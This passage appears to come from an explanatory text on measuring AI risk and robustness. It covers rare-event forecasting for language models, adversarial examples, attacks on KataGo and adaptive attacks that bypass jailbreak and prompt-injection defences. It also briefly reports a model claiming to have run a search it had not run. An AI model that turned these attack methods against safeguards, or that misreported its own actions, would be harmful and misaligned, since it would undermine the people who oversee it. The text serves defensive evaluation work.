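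*PAC-Bayes* bounds take another route. They cover a weighted mixture of models instead of a single one, and penalise mixtures that differ a lot from one chosen before seeing the data. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) starts from a version by Alquier and colleagues that allows unbounded losses. With probability at least 1−δ, for every mixture Q,

$$R(Q) \le \hat{R}(Q) + \frac{K + \ln(1/\delta) + \Psi}{\lambda}$$

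Here R̂(Q) is the mixture's average loss on the sample, R(Q) is its expected loss, K measures how far Q is from the mixture chosen in advance, and λ is a positive number that sets the trade-off. Engineers can calculate all of these except R(Q), which they want to bound, and Ψ, which depends on the unknown distribution of losses. The paper assumes that each model has a maximum loss, then bounds Ψ by using Hoeffding's inequality again. Other PAC-Bayes bounds require limits on the averages of the squared and cubed losses, according to a survey passage in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025).

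### Can the same data justify the assumption?

Chen notes that the proof also covers the variance, the gap between mean and median, and the top end of the distribution. All three are "uncontrollable", meaning that no number calculated from the sample is guaranteed to exceed the true value with any fixed probability above zero, even 1%. This is again because a hidden event can raise the variance or the maximum by any amount without appearing in the sample.

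No number of smaller losses can confirm a proposed upper limit on loss, although a single loss above the limit would refute it. Evidence for the limit has to come from outside the sample, such as from the physics of the machine or a theory about how the largest losses behave. For example, a brake supplier who knows a car's mass and top speed can calculate, without any tests, the most kinetic energy the car could carry into a crash.

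### Extrapolating to rare behaviour in language models

Chatbots receive billions of queries, while evaluators typically test them on a few thousand. Several research groups have tried to extrapolate from these small samples using theories about rare events. They mostly forecast how often a model misbehaves and count every failure equally, which avoids the problem of unbounded losses. They still have to predict events missing from the sample.

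Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took advantage of the randomness in a model's replies. A model may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. Each query therefore has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, and evaluators can measure p even on queries that nearly always get a safe answer. The method converts p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the riskiest queries, the share S(ψ) scoring above ψ often follows

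$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

This is a straight line, so the researchers fitted it to the ten highest scores and extended it to find the score that only one query in n would exceed.

The straight-line forecasts were tested on requests to four Anthropic models for dangerous chemical and biological information. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The gap was much larger for forecasts of the share of queries above a given risk level, where the error was about 0.8 powers of ten for the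 straight line and 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general, because calculating it takes little compute. The researchers also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the forecast can fail if the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast error into random noise, an error from fitting a straight line to a curved tail, and an error from missing kinds of input. The last error always biases the forecast downward. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk, defined as the chance of starting a reply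 with an offensive word, for all eleven models tested.

They propose training the model until the forecast works. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and only 0.32% of the prompts were highly effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But in a variant that let training raise risk scores and kept the same split into test and deployment prompts throughout, the model became more predictable by getting worse. The forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. To avoid this, the main method only lets training lower risk scores. It also needs examples of the rare attacks during training, so it doesn't help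 with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower problem they call *low probability estimation*, which is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular output when its inputs come from an exactly specified distribution. They fed random strings of tokens (words or word fragments) to tiny language models with one, two or four layers, and picked next tokens that the models produced with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always find nothing.

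*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distorted distribution in which the rare output is common, then corrects for the distortion. If an input is 1,000 times more likely in the distorted distribution than in the original, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. *Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability without searching for such inputs. The best version records the network's internal activations, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts as though they were independent, so that 65,000 recordings can stand in for about 4 billion. Both approaches outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs is sometimes infeasible. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, for example, but the probability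 of that output is easy to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran this comparison and found a weakness in the scoring, which adjusted all estimates with a formula that Wu and Hilton had fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as exactly zero. The extrapolation method never returned zero but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event could be nine successive one-in-ten steps. It was less biased but less consistent across outputs. They suggest that cautious safety auditors may prefer the method that overestimates, and they state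 that their own estimates are not certified bounds.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate probabilities over a model's random replies to one fixed query. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper also found that innocent rewording of a harmful request could change its probability of success by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) used no samples and instead calculated how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer. This method's advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer, but the paper showed this only for networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed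 inputs, which are very different from a chatbot.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with the rates after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for using the web browser as a calculator while claiming to have run a search. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering can reduce, but the limit set by sample size is harder to overcome. The team warns that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of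 missing it is about 90%.

These forecasts are useful for comparing models and for noticing that a rare failure is becoming more likely. They can't support a claim that a catastrophe is too rare to matter, because they are least reliable when the catastrophe is unlike anything in the sample.

### Capping the harm

Real accidents never cause infinite losses, and the theorem doesn't require them to. It still applies if every possible distribution has its own finite maximum loss, as long as nobody knows what that maximum is.

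If the loss has a known maximum, a finite sample can bound the expected harm, though the number of tests required may be impractical. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the expected harm is at most 1 unit per use takes 3B harmless tests, where B is the maximum loss in units. That is 30,000 tests for a maximum of 10,000 units, which is often feasible, but 300 million tests for a maximum of 100 million units.

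Engineers can choose B, the upper limit on a single loss. If a program pays invoices through a bank that refuses any transfer above $500, then after 1,500 transfers without a loss, the company can be 95% confident that the program loses at most $1 per transfer on average. Robot builders can similarly limit harm by using weak motors or low speeds, and a run-time guard can block dangerous actions by a learned controller.

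For this to work, the cap has to cover all the harm that counts. The $500 limit doesn't cap the harm from leaked customer records, and a legal limit on liability caps only what the company pays, which may be less than the harm to victims. The cap also has to match the unit of testing. If one fault can trigger a thousand wrong transfers in a night, the loss per transfer is still at most $500, but the loss per night can reach $500,000, and the transfers are no longer independent tests.

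Finally, the cap has to hold when the model fails. If the bank's check lets one oversized transfer through in every 100,000 and the company has no other limit, a rare catastrophic loss is possible again, and 1,500 clean transfers are almost no evidence against it. The evidence that the check works has to come from its design, which is likely to be much simpler than the model's.

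## Why can a model with high test accuracy be easy to attack?

If a system passes every test, we can estimate an upper bound on how often it fails on random inputs. But an attacker chooses the inputs, and may be able to trigger on every attempt a failure that random inputs would almost never cause.

*Adversarial risk*, the quantity in Mądry and colleagues' formula, is the expected loss after an adversary replaces each input with the point in its perturbation set that gives the highest loss. If every error counts as 1, adversarial risk is one minus robust accuracy.

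Adversarial risk can be close to 1 even when the ordinary error rate is close to 0. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier is wrong only in 1,000 evenly spaced intervals, each a billionth wide. Its error rate is one in a million, and 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of finding no errors. But no input is more than about 0.0005 from one of these intervals, so an adversary who can move each input by up to 0.001 can make the classifier fail every time. Adversarial risk depends on how close typical inputs are to the region where a model is wrong, whereas test accuracy depends on that region's total size.

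### Many small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could fool a different network trained on different data, so the weakness wasn't specific to one training run.

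*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linear behaviour is enough to make a model easy to attack, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and answers "stop" if the total is above zero. An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every other input by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1. A stop sign that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5, so the model no longer answers "stop".

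Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.03. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the score falls by 0.5 or more is below 1 in 10⁵⁴, so no feasible amount of testing with random noise would find the failure.

Suppose a model has N inputs, its weights have average size m, and each input changes by ε. An attacker shifts the score by εmN, while random noise typically shifts it by about εm√N. The attacker therefore shifts the score about √N times as far as noise does, or about 111 times as far for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

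A neural network has no single weight for each input, but its gradient indicates how a small change in each input would affect the loss. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests of the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the attack could change each pixel by at most ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on the altered digits. A neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training this kind of network on digits with random noise of the same size barely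 helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. Training it on the attacks themselves reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

The linear explanation can't be literally true of deep networks. Many of them consist of a huge number of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. But the network's output can still change roughly linearly along such a path, and there is some evidence that it does.

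### Errors in noise predict errors nearby

Image classifiers also make mistakes when random noise is large enough to see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that these mistakes and adversarial examples have the same origin. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear model, and that noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value causes an error with probability μ. The nearest error is then at a distance of

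$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point that has a share μ of the area under the standard bell curve to its left, which is −2.33 for μ = 1%. Images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 values each. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves such an image a distance of 5.54. If 1% of these noisy images cause errors, the formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error, which is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image.

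Ford and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most of the nearest errors they found were close to this prediction. For example, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189, so the match is only approximate. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

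The formula is exact for clean images only if the boundary is flat. A theorem gives a similar result for any classifier when the images already contain noise: at least half of them are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. But attackers usually start from clean images, and the theorem bounds the Euclidean distance to an error, not the maximum change per pixel.

Engineers can estimate μ by random sampling. So a test set with added noise can provide some evidence of adversarial examples, even though sampling would almost never find the nearest ones.

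### Does geometry make nearby errors inevitable?

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier decides which sphere a point is on. Their network made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving points along the inner sphere, which never changed the right answer. From a random starting point, the average distance to the nearest error they found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

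A simpler network shows how this can happen. It squares the 500 coordinates of a point (after a rotation), multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and checks whether the total is above 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, it also made no errors on 20 million random points, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the errors in the coefficients average out. An attacker can raise the total above 1 by moving a point on the inner sphere towards the coordinates whose coefficients are too high.

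Gilmer and colleagues proved that this fragility doesn't depend on the type of model. If any classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere in N dimensions, the average distance from a random point to an error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√N. This follows from *concentration of measure*, which means that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. The errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a single cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, the limit on the average distance is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for one in a million, so reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold only roughly doubles the limit.

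The limit disappears only if the classifier makes no errors, which the simpler network achieved when it had unlimited training data.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, the same researchers constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3, so the network was far more fragile than it had to be given the geometry.

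Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for images, treated as points in a cube with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half the cube, and let U be the highest probability density of that class, where 1 means that its images are spread evenly. The chance that a random image from the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, is at least

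$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. In a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, a change of size 1 spread evenly over the image moves each value by less than 1% of its range.

But U is enormous for real images, because most points in the cube look like static. Suppose the images of a class occupy a region in which each of the 12,288 values can vary over only half its range. U is then at least 2 to the power of 12,288, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 37. A change of that size, spread evenly, shifts every value by a third of its range, which is not subtle.

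The number of dimensions is therefore not the main problem. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, so that each had slightly more values than a CIFAR-10 photograph. Networks for CIFAR-10 were still far easier to attack, probably because photographs vary much more than digits. The limit for natural images can't be calculated because nobody knows their density. It is unlikely to be as strict as the sphere theorem suggests, since people recognise road signs despite tiny changes in the pixels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

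### Too little data, or fragile clues

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may fail to find it for lack of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in N dimensions, and the clouds overlap so much that any one coordinate is only weak evidence of the class. A classifier can still reach 99% accuracy after training on a single example, using that example's coordinates as its weights, because the noise in thousands of coordinates largely cancels in the sum. But each weight is mostly noise, and an attacker can push every coordinate against its weight. Averaging more examples makes the weights less noisy. To resist changes of up to ε per coordinate, the learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√N, and no learning method can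 do much better.

Their experiments were consistent with this. A network trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks classified its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of test images, compared with about 87% without an attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%. The theorem may not apply to MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. In a second model with two-valued inputs, rounding each input back to the nearest permitted value removes small changes, and the learner no longer needs extra data.

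*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks are fragile because they learn real but fragile patterns. A *feature* here is any number calculated from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and non-robust if an allowed perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

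"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial changes are meaningless noise by training networks on labels that looked wrong. The researchers slightly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the changes were noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

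| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because everything visible in that training set's images matched the wrong label. The network must have learned patterns in the tiny changes that also hold for normal images. This helps explain why one attack can fool several networks, since they may all have learned the same fragile features.

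The experiment is good evidence that such features exist, but these features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built adversarial examples that don't use them and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. The changes are also sometimes meaningful to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations from several networks and found recognisable shapes, including frogs.

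These explanations are compatible, but they differ on whether more accurate models will be harder to attack. On the spheres, a model can only become more robust by making fewer errors. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network can become more accurate by relying on more fragile features.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

If skill makes a program robust, we would expect to see this in the board game Go, where programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent, and where an attacker can only make legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

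The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely. A second adversary was then trained against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

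The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 *visits*, a measure of how many positions the program examines per move. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without help from a computer.

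KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on later versions of KataGo and tests of two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

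| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Different trick, using a "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
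| After nine rounds of training | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker in the table almost never won once the defender searched more deeply, and most of the other win rates are well below the original 97%. But each defended program still lost to some version of the ring attack, although Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against it. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings instead of rings in general. Defending against any one fixed attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender to beat them.

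Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and they knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's strong results against ordinary opponents had not revealed it.

### Are tiny changes a realistic threat?

Much of the research on images studies attackers who may change each pixel only slightly. Critics object that real attackers have easier options. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver can hide a number plate from a speed camera with a reflective spray, and a wanted person can wear a mask. An attacker can also submit ordinary photographs until the model misclassifies one, which takes about 29 attempts on average if the error rate is 3.5%. The critics add that training a network to resist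 tiny pixel changes often gives little protection against other changes.

This is a good objection to treating small pixel changes as a complete model of an attacker. It is weaker against adversarial risk itself, because the perturbation set can contain whatever the attacker can actually do. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) gives the example of malware that must get past a detector. The change doesn't have to be imperceptible, but the altered program must still run and do its damage. In Go, the attacker's options are the legal moves.

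Robustness to small changes is also a useful minimum standard. Adversarial risk cannot fall when the perturbation set grows, so a classifier that fails under small changes also fails against any attacker who can make those changes and others. A classifier that passes may still fail under larger changes, which the test does not cover.

Some misclassifications don't matter, however. Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, consider an automatic braking system that must keep a car at least 2 metres from any obstacle. They analyse the system twice, once as if its image classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong. If the car is safe in both cases, the classifier's errors in that situation are harmless. They search for errors only where the two results differ, and they give priority to realistic changes, such as moving other vehicles, though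 they consider arbitrary pixel changes worth studying for security. That seems the right priority for a braking system, where most danger comes from ordinary traffic. Designers of a malware detector have more reason to worry about strange inputs, because attackers look for inputs it misclassifies.

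## Can robustness be measured by attacking the model?

The obvious way to test a classifier against hostile inputs is to attack it. A program searches each test photograph's perturbation set for an alteration that changes the classifier's label. The measured robust accuracy is the share of photographs that keep the right label.

If the attack changes a photograph's label, the altered image is a counterexample, and the photograph is not robust. If the attack fails, either no alteration that changes the label exists or the search missed it. The test counts the photograph as robust in both cases, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

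### Between an attack and a proof

Suppose a weak attack leaves 700 of 1,000 photographs of road signs correctly labelled, a stronger one leaves 450, and a verifier proves that 300 keep the right label under every permitted alteration. The true robust accuracy on these photographs is then between 30% and 45%. The weak attack's 70% was a valid upper bound, but as an estimate of robust accuracy it was at least 25 points too high. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 150 photographs that survived both attacks but have not been proved robust. A better attack could lower the 45% and a better verifier could raise the 30% without any change to the classifier.

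Combining attacks can also lower the upper bound. If the weak attack succeeds on 20 photographs that the strong one missed, the bound falls to 43%. Averaging their results would be a mistake, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with handwritten digits. One verifier proved the model robust on 22% of the digits. Adding a second verifier that needs less computation raised this to 36%. The upper bound was 48%, so 12% of the digits remained undecided.

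Closing the gap completely is rarely practical. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in every case. It also notes that for networks that weren't trained to be easy to verify, the proven lower bound is often far too pessimistic and the attack figure is usually closer to the truth. This is a good reason to use attacks, provided they are strong.

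### How a defence can hide a weakness

The fast gradient sign method changes an image in one step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), the most common attack on image classifiers, takes many smaller steps:

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x_k), y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and P pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its value in the original photograph. The search is like climbing a hill in fog by always stepping uphill. If the ground is flat, the climber stays put, even with a summit a few metres away.

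A designer can make the gradient vanish without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a classifier scores "stop" 5 points above the only other label and converts this gap into a probability of 99.3%. The usual loss has a gradient proportional to the remaining 0.7%, which is large enough for PGD to follow. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier still gives every possible image the same label as before, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the gap is now 500 points, and the remaining probability is about 1 in 10²¹⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD makes no progress.

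*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this effect in a published classifier. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the attack much more effective.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described three ways defences spoil the gradient. Some include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Some make random choices, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Others run so many calculations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Attackers have a general method for overcoming each type of defence. They can substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, average over many random draws, or restate the problem to avoid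 the long calculation.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that an attack is failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. For example, an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, since it can replace the photograph with a different one. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. And an attacker who can read the network's weights shouldn't do worse than one who can't.

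### Defences that fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on spoiling the gradients that attackers use. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, and reduced the accuracy of four of the seven to 0%.

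The researchers found no such problem in the *adversarial training* of Mądry and colleagues, which attacks the network anew at each stage of training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. The network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Designers should therefore test a defence with *adaptive attacks*, which are built for that particular defence. Almost nobody did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everybody did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether this had solved the problem. They attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model.

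They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, but hadn't adapted the attack to the new defence. Others had their attack maximise a quantity that didn't reliably correspond to a wrong label, so even a perfect search might have failed. I suspect motivation matters too, because a designer who hopes that the defence works has little reason to keep looking after the first few attacks fail.

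### A standard attack and a ranking

Croce and Hein wanted a test that doesn't depend on the designer's skill or effort. Their *AutoAttack* runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and one uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences.

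The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack to compare models. Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust.

The main ranking uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The best robust accuracy was 66.56% in 2021. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% by adding to a trained network an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. That was still the highest figure among the 98 models in this category when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the catalogue.

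Out of 1,000 photographs, the record model gets 64 wrong without any attack, and AutoAttack makes it fail on about 183 more. The best ordinary classifier gets 5 wrong without an attack, though the two models differ in more than their training. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs.

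These results are poor for a task with ten classes and changes this small, after more than a decade of work. They are also only upper bounds on robustness, so a gain of 1.6 points could partly reflect a network whose adversarial examples are harder to find.

A defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" shows how far AutoAttack can be from the truth. It combines the network's internal signals for several blurred and noisy copies of each image. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, adding one improvement at a time:

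| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Same, using altered images made against a simplified copy of the defence | 32.6% |
| Same, averaging over the defence's random choices | 27.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% |

With 100 images, sampling error is about 6 points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point fall. RobustBench's rules don't allow defences that make random choices, as this one does, so AutoAttack's failure here doesn't discredit the ranking.

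A simple test would have exposed the problem earlier. Testers can retrain the last layer of a network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then check whether the attack finds it. The original evaluation's attack passed only 60% of the time. The organisers of the verification competition similarly hide counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers.

Reported attacks can also contain mistakes, so their results need to be checked before they are convincing. One of the defence's designers found that a bug in the first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues had allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permit. The corrected attack saves its altered images, and a separate program checks that each one stays within the limit and gets a wrong label.

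### Twelve defences for language models

Attacks on chatbots come in two main kinds. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to obtain content that the developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in a web page, email or file to make a model that reads it do something other than the user's task. Designers often test their defences on a fixed set of known attacks and report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that work.

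In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a study of 12 such defences. It assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power and adapt to the defence. The researchers used several kinds of automated search and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers for most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

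| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Above 95% success |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Success in every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
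| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test to spot manipulation | Bypassed in every case |
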